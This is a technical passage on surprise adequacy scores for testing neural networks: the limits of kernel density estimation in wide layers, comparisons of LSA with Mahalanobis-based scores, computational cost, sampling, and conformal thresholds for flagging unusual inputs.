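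## Judging what the density means in a hundred or more dimensions

Repairing the covariance matrix lets the program finish but does not make the estimated density accurate. In a wide layer, no realistic training set is large enough for that, because the number of data points needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

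For smooth densities and the best bandwidth, the expected squared error of a kernel density estimate from n traces of d neurons shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)). Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* derive this rate and state a theorem that no other estimator converges faster over the same class of densities. Halving the error takes 2.4 times as many traces with one neuron, 11 times as many with ten, and 8.6 billion times as many with 128. The notes call estimating the true density "hopeless" when d is large.

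The online chapter *The curse of dimensionality* turns the rate into sample sizes. Matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes 251 points in two dimensions and 63,096 in eight. These figures compare only the rates and leave out constants that also depend on d. Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation uses a more concrete test: how many points does it take to estimate the peak of a Gaussian density with a typical error below about 32%? (The exact condition is a mean squared error of less than a tenth of the squared density.) Solving that condition numerically gives:

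| Dimensions | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
| 128 | about 10¹²⁶ |

By this standard, a class with 5,000 training inputs has enough traces for six neurons but not for seven. A tester therefore can't read LSA in a wide layer as the logarithm of an accurate density. But the scores could still rank inputs in a sensible order even if their values are badly wrong.

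### What the sum does with 5,000 traces

To see what determines the order, suppose a class has 5,000 traces from 128 neurons and the traces follow a Gaussian distribution. Because the bandwidth matrix is a multiple of the covariance matrix, any invertible linear transformation of the traces adds the same constant to every LSA value, so we can assume that the neurons are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Each bump then has a width of 0.94, which is Scott's factor, in every direction. The figures below for this model are approximate.

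Each training trace contributes a term exp(−eᵢ) to the density, where eᵢ is half its scaled squared distance from the test input. For an ordinary new input, the eᵢ have a mean of about 146 and a standard deviation of about 16.

A sum of such terms behaves like an average only if the eᵢ vary little. If the eᵢ are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the terms that contribute most to the theoretical average lie about σ standard deviations from the mean. The most extreme of n traces lies only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations out, which is 4.1 for 5,000 traces. With σ = 16, the sample therefore lacks the terms that contribute most to the theoretical average, and its few largest terms make up nearly all of the sum.

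The average training trace is 16 units from the test input and the nearest is about 13, but the exponential turns this difference into a factor of more than 10²² between their terms. Even the second-nearest trace contributes only about a twentieth as much as the nearest, though it is typically just 0.2 units farther away.

In *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, Biroli and Mézard (2024) analysed this effect without the normal approximation, which exaggerates it. They let n and d grow together while keeping (ln n)/d fixed, and found two critical bandwidths. Above the higher one, the estimate is an ordinary average with Gaussian fluctuations. Between the two, many traces still contribute, but the fluctuations have heavy tails. Below the lower one, a few traces dominate the sum.

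Their equations give critical bandwidths of 1.86 and 1.58 for the model class, both far above the 0.94 from Scott's rule. At 0.94, it would take about 10¹⁴ traces to keep a few traces from dominating the sum. Their formula for each trace's share of the sum implies that the nearest trace alone contributes at least 65% on average.

Their theory describes a limit, but they also checked it by simulation. With 164 points in 51 dimensions and a width of 3, the logarithm of the estimate clustered around the value predicted from the theoretical average. With a width of 0.9 it did not, because rare datasets with very high estimates raised the average. Scott's factor for that sample is 0.91, so the result at 0.9 also shows how an estimate with Scott's bandwidth behaves. In another test, with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the predicted and measured quality of the estimate agreed closely.

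Changing the bandwidth does not solve the problem. A bandwidth above 1.58 makes each bump more than one and a half times as wide as the class and gives the estimated density about 3.5 times the variance of the traces. Biroli and Mézard also found that, for Gaussian data, the bandwidth that gives new points the highest average log-density is always in the range where a few traces dominate. That bandwidth is about 1.1 in the model class.

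Under the true density, an ordinary input has a negative log-density of about 182. LSA averages about 211, so the estimated density is trillions of times too low. Even at the best bandwidth, LSA would be about 21 points too high.

### Why the ranking resembles Mahalanobis distance

In many dimensions, the distance to the nearest training trace is closely tied to the distance from the class mean, which MDSA measures. An input far from the mean is far from every training trace, so even if the nearest trace decides the score, LSA does not depend mostly on whether a trace happens to lie close by. The table shows this for the model class, with LSA given relative to an ordinary input.

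| Distance from the class mean (MDSA) | Distance to the nearest trace | LSA relative to an ordinary input | Variation due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | −50 | ±2 |
| 11.3 (ordinary) | 12.8 | 0 | ±4 |
| 20 | 19.5 | +120 | ±7 |
| 40 | 37.9 | +720 | ±15 |

For inputs far outside the class, LSA rises roughly with the square of the distance from the mean. Where the nearest trace happens to lie shifts the score by a few points, while moving the input from 20 to 40 units from the mean adds about 600. LSA and MDSA therefore rank such inputs almost identically.

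Ordinary inputs differ much less in their distance from the mean, so chance matters more. Within the model class, the correlation between LSA and squared Mahalanobis distance is between 0.85 and 0.9.

### High density does not mean typical

In the first row of the table, almost all the traces lie between 9 and 14 units from the mean, even though the Gaussian density is highest at the mean. With this many dimensions, the region near the mean has so little volume that almost no traces fall in it.

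An input whose trace sat exactly at the mean would be unlike any training input, yet its LSA score would make it look extremely familiar. The score would be about 50 points below the average for ordinary inputs, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 8. A blurred or featureless image could produce a trace like this if it moved every neuron towards its class average. MDSA would be 0, its lowest possible value. Nearest-neighbour distance would also make the input look familiar, since it falls from 12.8 for ordinary inputs to 8.8 at the mean.

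The remedy is to treat unusually low scores as suspicious too. For example, if ordinary held-out inputs of a class score between 185 and 240, an input at 160 is worth checking even though it would rank last by surprise. Attacked images that score below the originals, as in the C&W results on MNIST, could be a mild case of the same effect. The published AUCs can't confirm this because they don't measure how far the traces were from the class mean.

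### What the published rankings show

In 2023, Kim and colleagues measured how closely the three surprise scores agreed in ranking the same inputs. The table gives the rank correlations for their image classifiers, including one for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The last column shows the largest difference in AUC between LSA and MDSA, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's attack-detection results at the default variance threshold. It leaves out C&W because the regression may have reversed that attack's MNIST result.

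| Network | Neurons in the layer | LSA and MDSA | LSA and DSA | Largest AUC difference, LSA and MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 128 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| MNIST | 128 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 7.7 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-100, LSA and MDSA rank inputs in almost the same order and detect attacks about equally well. Their correlation on CIFAR-10 is about what the Gaussian model predicts, but MNIST does not fit the model well, so the resemblance does not hold in general.

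Agreement on MNIST may be weaker partly because LSA includes the determinant of each class's bandwidth matrix and MDSA does not, a difference unrelated to nearest traces. If one class's activations have standard deviations 10% larger than another's, that adds 12 points to the LSA of every input in the first class but doesn't change its MDSA. A tester can remove this effect by computing the correlation within each class. Differences between classes can't fully explain low correlations, though, because the two driving networks have no classes, yet their correlations between LSA and MDSA were 0.73 and 0.88.

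DSA agrees with LSA on SVHN but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. DSA does not scale distances by the covariance, and it divides them by the distance to another class. The two scores also detect different attacks on CIFAR-10. For BIM-B, LSA reached an AUC of 99.63% and DSA only 65.61%, while for C&W, LSA reached 50.26% and DSA 79.88%. BIM-B may move traces mainly in directions where the training data vary little, and LSA and MDSA magnify such movements while DSA does not.

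The same paper has indirect evidence on how much individual traces matter. Kim and colleagues fitted LSA to a random 10% of the training data and compared its ranking with the full-data ranking. The correlation was 0.94 on MNIST, 0.98 on SVHN and 0.95 on CIFAR-10. In the Gaussian model, it would be only about 0.7, because a 10% sample omits an input's nearest trace 90% of the time.

Real rankings thus seem to depend less on individual traces than the model predicts. The test inputs' distances from the class may vary more than those of Gaussian inputs, or the traces may occupy fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. Fixed differences between classes also raise the correlation. These rankings are stable even though the densities are inaccurate.

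### Do the activations really fill 128 dimensions?

The traces of a trained network may not spread out in every direction, although the argument so far assumes they do. In a classifier with ten classes, the outputs depend on only ten weighted sums of the last hidden layer's neurons, so the network gains little from using every direction. Training also pulls the traces of each class together, and in the extreme case, known as neural collapse, each class shrinks almost to a single point.

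The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of dimensions along which they actually vary. Traces that lie on a curved ten-dimensional surface have an intrinsic dimension of 10, even if each trace is a list of 128 numbers.

The number of dimensions could determine whether many traces contribute to the density or a few dominate it, which happens when the bandwidth is below a critical value. With 5,000 Gaussian traces in ten dimensions, the critical bandwidth is about 0.44 and Scott's factor is 0.54, so many traces contribute. The two values cross at about 18 dimensions. At 64 dimensions, the critical bandwidth is 1.23 and Scott's factor is 0.88, so a few traces dominate.

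Kim and Yoo plotted the activation traces of their CIFAR-10 classifier, and the plot showed one cluster per class. They had first reduced the traces to 50 principal components, then to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. Such a plot can reveal separate clusters, but it can't show whether a cluster has ten dimensions or 50.

A low intrinsic dimension may not help LSA. Suppose the traces have a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the other 118, so that a tester might describe them as ten-dimensional. The bandwidth matrix is narrower in directions where the traces vary less, so it gives all 128 directions equal weight. For Gaussian traces, LSA then behaves exactly as it would if every direction had a variance of 1.

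A kernel with a single width would be largely insensitive to the 118 narrow directions, and so would LSA after a projection onto the ten principal components. But a small departure is most informative in those narrow directions, so the tester has to choose between a density that is easier to estimate and a more sensitive detector.

If the ten-dimensional surface is curved, rescaling cannot spread the traces evenly through all 128 dimensions, so the nearest traces remain closer than the Gaussian model predicts. But Scott's factor still uses the number of neurons, which gives a width of 0.94, while a ten-dimensional dataset of the same size would get 0.54. The kernels therefore extend well beyond the surface, so inputs just off it may look familiar.

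### A few Gaussians instead of thousands of kernels

The theorem on convergence rates applies to estimators that assume little more than smoothness. An estimator that assumes a particular shape for the density can need far fewer traces if that assumption is roughly right.

MLSA, which Kim and Yoo proposed in 2021, fits a Gaussian mixture to the traces:

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Each component j has a weight wⱼ, a mean μⱼ and a covariance matrix Cⱼ, and the score is again −log f(x). They describe the kernel estimate as the special case in which all components share the same parameters except their positions. With a single component, MLSA ranks the inputs of a class exactly as MDSA does. With several, the score of an input far from all of them depends mainly on its Mahalanobis distance to one component. The score therefore depends mainly on the nearest cluster instead of the nearest trace,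 which makes it less dependent on chance.

The mixture assumes that each cluster is roughly elliptical and has enough traces to estimate its covariance. For 128 neurons, a covariance matrix has 8,256 separate entries. If 5,000 traces are split evenly among five components, each component gets 1,000, and the squared distances of new inputs come out about 15% too large. With ten components, they come out about 35% too large. A CIFAR-100 class has only about 500 traces, so with 64 neurons and four components the squared distances would roughly double.

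Kim and Yoo also proposed a clustered version of MDSA. It divides the traces into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each trace to the nearest cluster centre, and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette index. For each trace, this index compares A, the average distance to the other members of its cluster, with B, the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

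S = (B − A) / max(A, B)

Values near 1 indicate well-separated clusters. The index is undefined for a single cluster because B requires another cluster, so it can't show that one cluster is enough. It's therefore worth comparing the mixture with a single Gaussian on held-out inputs before splitting a class.

In experiments on text, the original scores were good enough for classifying whole texts, and adding clusters helped little. The clustered versions could do better at labelling names and places. Finding answers to questions in a passage remained difficult for every version. These results support using a mixture when plots or held-out scores show several clusters within a class, but not as a general replacement for LSA.

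### One density per channel

In *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020), Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues avoided estimating a high-dimensional density. They averaged each channel of a convolutional network to a single number, as for an ordinary activation trace. They then fitted a separate one-dimensional kernel estimate to each channel's averages over 5,000 random training images, which is enough for an accurate estimate in one dimension. The method uses the channels of all layers, so users don't have to choose one. It needs no class labels, so it also works for networks that do not classify.

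A logistic regression combines the channel densities into a weighted sum, and a high sum indicates a familiar input. Erdil and colleagues trained the weights to separate training images from versions attacked with FGSM. They set each channel's bandwidth from nearest-neighbour distances, and also used attacked images to choose which neighbour to measure to. The method therefore assumes that other kinds of novelty disturb roughly the same channels as FGSM.

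They tested it on two image classifiers and on networks that mark out regions in brain scans. The unfamiliar inputs for the classifiers were house numbers, other photographs and pure noise. For the brain networks, they were scans from other hospitals or a different type of magnetic resonance image. They reported better detection than earlier methods in almost all cases.

The individual densities ignore how channels vary together. Erdil and colleagues argue that the regression accounts for these dependencies, though it does so only partly. Its weights can adjust for channels that carry overlapping information, but a weighted sum of one-channel densities cannot detect when values that are typical for each channel break the usual relation between channels.

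Suppose two channels are always both high or both low on the training data. Whatever the weights, the method's scores for the two mismatched inputs, high–low and low–high, add up to the same total as its scores for high–high and low–low. The method therefore can't rank both mismatches as less familiar than both normal combinations. LSA can do this if its covariance matrix is usable.

Adding densities instead of their logarithms also limits the influence of any one channel. Once a channel's activation is far enough outside the training range, its density is practically zero, so an activation 50 standard deviations out counts the same as one 10 standard deviations out. This protects the score against a single erratic channel but weakens the response to an extreme value that signals a real fault.

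### Deciding whether the kernels earn their place

A tester can check whether a few traces dominate the score by computing the effective number of traces for each of several hundred ordinary held-out inputs. This number is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares, where a trace's share is its kernel term divided by the sum of all the terms. It is 1 if a single trace contributes the whole sum and 100 if 100 traces contribute equally. If it is below about 3 for most inputs, the score is closer to a nearest-neighbour distance than to a density.

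The tester can next rank the inputs of interest within each class by both LSA and MDSA and compare the two orders. If the orders agree almost completely, the kernels add little, and MDSA is the simpler choice as well as the faster one. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use, and Weiss and Tonella describe it as an alternative to LSA that estimates likelihood more efficiently.

If the orders differ, an input with a high LSA and a low MDSA may lie in a gap between two clusters of its class, where the class mean is a poor reference point. If there are several such inputs, a mixture is worth trying. An input with a low LSA and a high MDSA probably lies beside an isolated training trace. The tester should look at the training input that produced the trace, since it may be a legitimate rare case or a mislabelled image that gives similar misclassified inputs a low LSA.

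## Keeping the running time and memory within bounds

With a large network, most of the computation in LSA happens before the tester scores any test inputs, because every training input needs a forward pass (a run through the network). Fitting the density and comparing the traces take much less computation if the program does the arithmetic efficiently.

N is the number of training inputs, n the number in one class and d the number of neurons in the layer. As an example, suppose there are a million training images split equally among 100 classes, a layer of 2,048 neurons and 10,000 test images. Suppose also that the network needs 5 billion multiplications per image, which is typical of a mid-sized image classifier, and that the processor performs a trillion per second, a modest rate for a graphics processor (GPU).

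| Step | Grows with | Multiplications | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes over the training set | N | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 83 minutes |
| Covariance matrices | N·d² | 4.2 × 10¹² | 4 seconds |
| Factorisation | d³ for each class | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 seconds |
| Forward passes over the test set | Number of test inputs | 5 × 10¹³ | 50 seconds |
| Comparison of test and training traces | n·d for each test input | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.2 seconds |

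The traces take up 8.2 gigabytes in single precision and twice that in double, and the 100 covariance matrices add 3.4 gigabytes. With one pooled density instead of 100, each test input would be compared with a hundred times as many traces, which would take 20 seconds.

Weiss and Tonella describe kernel density estimates as slow to fit, with a running time quadratic or even cubic in the number of training inputs. This applies to a bandwidth search by leave-one-out likelihood, which compares every pair of traces within a class, but not to Scott's rule, which needs only the covariance matrix.

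### What the published timings measure

Kim and colleagues timed the three surprise scores in 2023 on machines with an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, an Intel i7-8700 processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. Dave-2 and Chauffeur are their two driving networks. The last column gives the number of kernel terms that LSA needs for the standard test set, calculated from the dataset sizes and assuming that all classes are equally large.

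| Network | LSA (seconds) | DSA (seconds) | MDSA (seconds) | Kernel terms (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84 | 494 | 8 | 50 |
| SVHN | 325 | 1,805 | 16 | 191 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 | 432 | 26 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27 | 333 | 20 | 5 |
| Dave-2 | 68 | – | 0.08 | 569 |
| Chauffeur | 92 | – | 0.14 | 569 |
| ImageNet | 16,276 | – | 15,304 | 64 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training and test images, but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes. LSA took 63 seconds longer than MDSA on CIFAR-10 and only 7 seconds longer on CIFAR-100. Splitting the data by class therefore saves time as well as improving the score. The driving networks have no classes, so LSA compares each test image with all 101,396 training images, and it took several hundred times as long as MDSA. The MDSA times for these two networks are too short to include running the training images through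 them, so the timing evidently started from stored traces.

On ImageNet, LSA and MDSA take nearly the same time because both need the same forward passes. These took about 11,000 seconds in each case, or 67% of the total time for LSA and 72% for MDSA. LSA also adds relatively little computation there. With 1,000 classes, it compares each test image with only about 1,281 traces, so the total number of kernel terms is close to that for MNIST. A tester with a large network and many classes therefore saves little time by switching to MDSA, at least for a single run over the test set.

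The LSA times are longer than the arithmetic requires. On MNIST, 50 million terms of 120 neurons each need 6 billion multiplications, which would take a desktop processor roughly a second. But older versions of SciPy's estimator multiply the displacement from every training trace by the inverse of H, which takes about d² multiplications per term instead of d, or 720 billion on MNIST. If this explains the 77-second difference between LSA and MDSA, the processor ran at about 9 billion multiplications a second. The same calculation gives 10 billion for SVHN and 13 billion for CIFAR-10. These similar rates suggest that most of the time went into the repeated products.

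A tester can reduce the running time by transforming all the traces once so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity. Current versions of SciPy do this automatically but repeat it at every call, so it is faster to pass all the test traces of a class in one call.

In 2022, Weiss and Tonella timed how long each score took to rank a full MNIST test set, averaging over an ordinary set and one that also contains corrupted images. Per-class LSA took 152 seconds, per-class MDSA 60, DSA 1,060 and a softmax score 1. Their traces had 1,600 numbers, compared with at most 128 in the 2023 timings, which probably explains much of the difference between the two MDSA times. The softmax score needs no training traces, so it takes almost no time beyond the prediction itself.

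The 2021 timings by Weiss and colleagues cover only the scoring of 10,000 MNIST test images, not the fit or the collection of training traces. On a 2019 MacBook Pro, their rewrite reduced the time for LSA from 10 seconds to 4. On a Linux desktop, the original and rewritten versions of LSA both took 12 seconds, while their multithreaded version of DSA reduced its time from 132 seconds to 4. DSA was therefore three times as fast as LSA on that machine, although Kim and colleagues found that it took about six times as long on MNIST. Because running times differ this much between programs, it is unwise to choose a score by its published running time.

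### Fitting the density to a sample

The simplest way to reduce the time and memory that depend on the training set is to use only a sample of it. Drawing the sample before running the network also reduces the number of forward passes. On ImageNet, a 30% sample reduced the time for LSA from 16,276 seconds to 5,024, almost in proportion.

Kim and colleagues repeated their sampling experiment 20 times at each sample size. The table sets the average rank correlation for LSA with a 10% sample beside the running time, for the networks where the sample was large enough to fit:

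| Network | Rank correlation with the full data | Time with the sample (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 12 | 7.0 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 50 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 17 | 5.3 |
| Dave-2 | 0.92 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Chauffeur | 0.97 | 34 | 2.7 |

The speed-up is less than tenfold because some work, such as running the test inputs through the network, does not depend on the number of training inputs. On Chauffeur this work seems to take about 28 of the 92 seconds. With half the data, all five correlations are at least 0.98, but LSA runs only 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast.

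Testers label the top-ranked inputs first, so they can check the ranking by drawing two separate samples, ranking the same pool with each, and counting how many inputs appear in both top hundreds. This check is more direct than correlation over the whole test set, which can be high even when the top-ranked inputs differ.

Weiss and colleagues measured detection instead of rank agreement, again on MNIST with 100 retrained networks. LSA separated altered images from clean ones almost as well with half the training data as with all of it. DSA was less sensitive to sample size, and its AUC for adversarial images fell by less than 1% with a third of the data. On the MacBook, a 10% sample reduced the scoring time for LSA from 4.24 seconds to 0.84.

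They also tried two selective ways of sampling for DSA. One keeps the training inputs with the lowest surprise, to leave out noise and mislabelled images. The other removes near-duplicates, so that no two remaining traces of a class are closer than a chosen distance. They ruled out both for LSA because a density estimate depends on how often each kind of trace occurs.

Suppose 900 traces of a class form one cluster and 100 form another of the same size and shape. The density at the centre of the larger cluster is nine times as high, so LSA is 2.2 lower there. Thinning both clusters to the same spacing leaves them with about the same number of traces, and the difference disappears. Keeping only unsurprising inputs also distorts the estimate, because it removes the rare but legitimate traces at the edges. This reduces the variances in the covariance matrix and makes test inputs similar to the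 removed traces look more novel than they are.

A tester can remove duplicates and still preserve the frequencies by weighting each remaining trace by the number of traces it represents. SciPy's estimator accepts such weights. The objection to thinning is also weaker in a wide layer, because the nearest trace often contributes most of the density and a near-duplicate beside it can lower LSA by at most 0.7. Weiss and colleagues did not test this.

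When class sizes are uneven, sampling the same percentage of each class can leave too few traces in the small ones. A 10% sample of a class with 300 inputs leaves only 30, while a class with 50,000 could be sampled at far less than 10%. Setting a maximum number of traces per class, and keeping every input of the classes below it, reduces only the large classes. The tester can draw this sample by training label, which is known before any forward pass, and regroup the traces by predicted class afterwards.

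### Faster kernel sums

Some algorithms approximate a kernel sum without visiting every data point. Whether they suit LSA depends on the kind of error they allow. An error of up to 10% of the density is harmless because it changes LSA by only about 0.1, however surprising the input is. But an additive error, which has a fixed absolute size, can be larger than the entire density of a surprising input.

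The methods estimate the mean kernel value μ, which is the average of exp(−eᵢ) over the training traces. In a wide layer, μ is tiny. For 5,000 Gaussian traces of 128 neurons with Scott's factor, μ is about 10⁻⁴⁴ for an ordinary test input.

Tree methods and the related fast multipole methods group distant points and treat each group as a single point. In low dimensions, this reduces the work for all pairs of n points from n² to about n log n (Charikar and Siminelakis, 2018, *Hashing-Based-Estimators for Kernel Density in High Dimensions*). But the running time of these methods grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes them unsuitable for deep-learning models (Indyk, Kapralov and colleagues, 2025, *Improved Algorithms for Kernel Matrix-Vector Multiplication Under Sparsity Assumptions*). In the 128-neuron example, the nearest trace lies 13 units from the test input and the average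 trace 16, so there are hardly any distant groups to form.

Hashing-based estimators were designed for high dimensions. A hash function assigns each trace to a bucket so that nearby traces are more likely to share one. For a test input, the program looks up its bucket, picks a random training trace from it, and divides that trace's kernel value by the probability that the two share a bucket. After a correction for the size of the bucket, the result is correct on average. Averaging the results from many hash functions reduces the noise.

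To reach a relative error of ε, random sampling of the traces needs about 1/(ε²μ) terms in the worst case, and Charikar and Siminelakis reduced this to about 1/(ε²√μ). Later work improved the exponent of μ from 0.5 to 0.25, the figure that *Dynamic Similarity Graph Construction with Kernel Density Estimation* (2025) uses, and to 0.173, the best value that Indyk and colleagues report. With ε = 0.1 and the μ of the example, the requirements are as follows, leaving out constants:

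| Method | Terms or features per test input |
|---|---|
| Direct sum | 5,000 |
| Random sampling | 10⁴⁶ |
| Hashing, exponent 0.5 | 10²⁴ |
| Hashing, exponent 0.173 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Random Fourier features | More than 10⁸⁸ |

The direct sum is clearly the better choice here. The theory of hashing assumes that μ is not much smaller than 1/n, which holds if each test input has at least one training point within about a bandwidth of it. Activation traces in a wide layer do not meet this condition. The guarantees are for the worst case, so a method can do better in practice, as uniform sampling does when it preserves the ranking. Hashing could help with very many traces in few dimensions. For a million traces projected onto ten principal components, it would need about 170,000 terms instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

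Random Fourier features, the last method in the table, replace the kernel with a product of random sine and cosine features. The program averages these features over the training set once, so each test input needs only a single product with that average, however large the training set is. In *New Bounds for Kernel Sums via Fast Spherical Embeddings*, Wagner (2026) improved the running time for some combinations of error and data spread, and asked whether a time of about d + 1/ε² was possible. In *Random Fourier Features in Near-Linear Time*, Mahabadi, Silwal and Wagner (2026) later showed that it is, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no feature map for the Gaussian kernel can be much faster.

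This advance does not help LSA because it guarantees only a bound on additive error. With ε = 0.01, the estimates for an ordinary input and a very unusual one would both be noise around zero. Many estimates would be negative and have no logarithm.

*Even Faster Kernel Matrix Linear Algebra via Density Estimation* (Shah, Silwal and Xu, 2025) speeds up calculations for batches of points, but its algorithm relies on a fast hashing-based density estimator and so has the same difficulty with tiny densities.

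What does work in high dimensions is the direct sum, done in batches on a GPU. Wagner notes that ordinary matrix multiplication is already highly optimised, and a batch of squared distances is mostly a matrix multiplication:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2xᵀy

where x and y are transformed traces. The formula also saves memory. Weiss and Tonella calculated that DSA could need 98.3 gigabytes on MNIST if eight threads each compared 32 test inputs with 60,000 traces of 1,600 numbers, because the program holds every difference between two traces at once. The same trap exists for LSA. With the formula, the program stores one number per pair instead of 1,600, or 61 megabytes in total. Subtracting the class mean from all traces first limits the rounding error when two traces lie close together.

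### Why the authors of LSA turned to MDSA

Once the covariance matrix is ready, MDSA takes about d² multiplications per test input and LSA takes about n·d, which is n/d times as many. This ratio is 39 for a class of 5,000 traces with 128 neurons, but only 5 in the million-image example. MDSA also does not require storing the traces.

The difference matters most for a segmentation network, which assigns a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian to every pixel. The 2020 study *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* applied MDSA to one used for autonomous driving. If the tester scores each pixel separately, an image of a million pixels requires a million scores. Suppose each class has 10,000 traces of 128 numbers. At a trillion multiplications a second, scoring 100,000 such images would take about 36 hours with LSA and 27 minutes with MDSA.

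Kim and colleagues recommended MDSA in 2023 because it takes little computation and correlates with the other two scores. The timings support the recommendation for networks without classes and for classes with many traces. Part of their theoretical argument is less convincing. They expect matrix inversion to take up most of MDSA's computation because traces typically have many more values than there are inputs, but in that case the covariance matrix has no inverse. The single layers they tested had far fewer neurons than there were training inputs, so computing the covariance matrix takes more computation than inverting it.

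### Large language models

Companies that train large language models often keep the training data private, and the data would be too large for LSA in any case. Storing a trace of 8,192 numbers for each of ten trillion tokens would take about 330 petabytes in single precision. The tester also needs access to the hidden activations, which services that return only text do not provide.

A tester with access to the model could replace the training set with a reference set, such as a million prompts of the kind the system is meant to handle, and store one trace per prompt. With 500 tokens per prompt and a model of 70 billion parameters, the forward passes would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ multiplications, or four days at 10¹⁴ per second. The traces would take up 33 gigabytes. Scoring a new prompt against all of them would take about 8 billion multiplications, an eighth of the number needed to run the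 model on one token. The kernel sum is therefore manageable at this scale, and most of the computation would go into running the model on the reference set.

MDSA has an advantage over LSA when the reference data arrive as a stream too large to store. Weiss and Tonella point to algorithms that update a covariance matrix one input at a time, so the program can discard each trace after using it. The matrix for 8,192 neurons takes up about half a gigabyte, however long the stream is. LSA has to keep traces, but it can keep a fixed-size sample in which every trace in the stream has the same chance of ending up. The program stores the first k traces, then gives the i-th trace a k/i chance of replacing a randomly chosen stored trace.

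When LSA is computed against a reference set instead of the training data, a high score means that a prompt is unlike the reference prompts, even though the training data may contain thousands of similar texts. The score can then be used to detect when users depart from the intended use of a system, but not to find gaps in the training data.

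## Turning scores into a ranking or a threshold

The tester has to decide which inputs to label first, or which score should trigger an alarm. Raw LSA values are a poor basis for either decision. A change of units that multiplies every activation by c adds d ln c to every score, so a threshold set before the change no longer applies. This shift leaves the ranking the same, but differences between classes do change it.

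### Why a global ranking can favour whole classes

Every score in a class includes the term ½ log|H|, so a class with widely spread traces has high scores. The density of such a class is correctly lower everywhere, because the same number of inputs fills a larger volume. But a tester can't use this term to judge whether an input is unusual for its class.

Take the Gaussian model with 128 neurons and 5,000 traces per class, in which ordinary new inputs score about 211 with a standard deviation of 8. Let the cats follow this model, and let the trucks have activations with standard deviations 20% smaller. The trucks' scores are then lower by 128 × ln(1/0.8), or about 29 points. Treating the scores as normally distributed gives:

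| Input | LSA | Percentile within its class |
|---|---|---|
| Average cat | 211 | 50 |
| Cat more unusual than 90% of cats | 221 | 90 |
| Average truck | 182 | 50 |
| Truck more unusual than 99% of trucks | 201 | 99 |

The very unusual truck ranks below the average cat. In a pool of 1,000 ordinary cats and 1,000 ordinary trucks, practically all of the 200 highest scores belong to cats, so a tester who can label only 200 inputs would see few trucks, if any.

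Replacing each score with its percentile among ordinary inputs of the same predicted class removes the offset between classes. It also corrects for differences in spread, which subtracting the class average would not. Unusually low scores are then easy to find because they fall below about the first percentile.

### Why the training scores cannot set the threshold

Percentiles computed from the training inputs' own scores would be too low, because each training input has a kernel centred on its own trace. In the example with four training activations, the kernel at 4.0 lowers the LSA at that point from 9.31 to 1.61.

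In a wide layer, the training input's own kernel determines almost the whole score. Its term in the sum is exp(0) = 1, so the sum is at least 1, and the score of a training input can never exceed

log n + (d/2) log 2π + ½ log|H|

In the Gaussian model this limit is 8.5 + 117.6 − 8.3 = 117.9. The next-largest term is typically around exp(−93), so every training input scores almost exactly 117.9, however isolated it is. An ordinary new input scores about 93 points more. Even an input at the class mean, the most familiar position possible, scores about 161, so a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores would flag every new input.

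Training traces can get higher density scores than traces from new inputs. Leaving each training trace out of its own density estimate removes most of this effect, but the network was still fitted to the training inputs, so their traces may match the class more closely than those of new inputs. To set a threshold, the tester needs held-out inputs that were not used to train the network or to choose the layer and bandwidth.

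### Calibrating with held-out inputs

Statisticians call a percentile of this kind a conformal p-value. To compute it, the tester:

1. Runs the held-out ordinary inputs through the network, groups them by predicted class and computes their LSA.
2. Scores the test input and finds the m held-out inputs with the same predicted class.
3. Counts how many of those m inputs score at least as high as the test input. Call this number k.
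4. Computes p = (k + 1)/(m + 1), and flags the input if p is no greater than the chosen false-alarm rate α.

If 9 of 999 held-out cats score at least as high as a new cat, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that adding 1 to both numbers prevents p-values of zero and makes the guarantee exact for any number of held-out inputs. The guarantee is that an ordinary input will trigger a false alarm with probability at most α, provided it comes from the same distribution as the held-out inputs. If the camera changes, this condition no longer holds, and the false-alarm rate can rise sharply.

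The procedure groups inputs by predicted class, so it needs no labels. The class-specific p-values in *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (2024) condition on the true class instead, which a tester does not know for a new input.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn. As *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out, it does not ensure that the rate holds for the particular set in use. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the distribution of the actual rate when there are no ties between scores. It is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(m + 1) rounded down. The table gives the range that contains the actual rate for 80% of calibration sets:

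| Held-out inputs in the class | Target of 1% | Target of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.1% to 2.3% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
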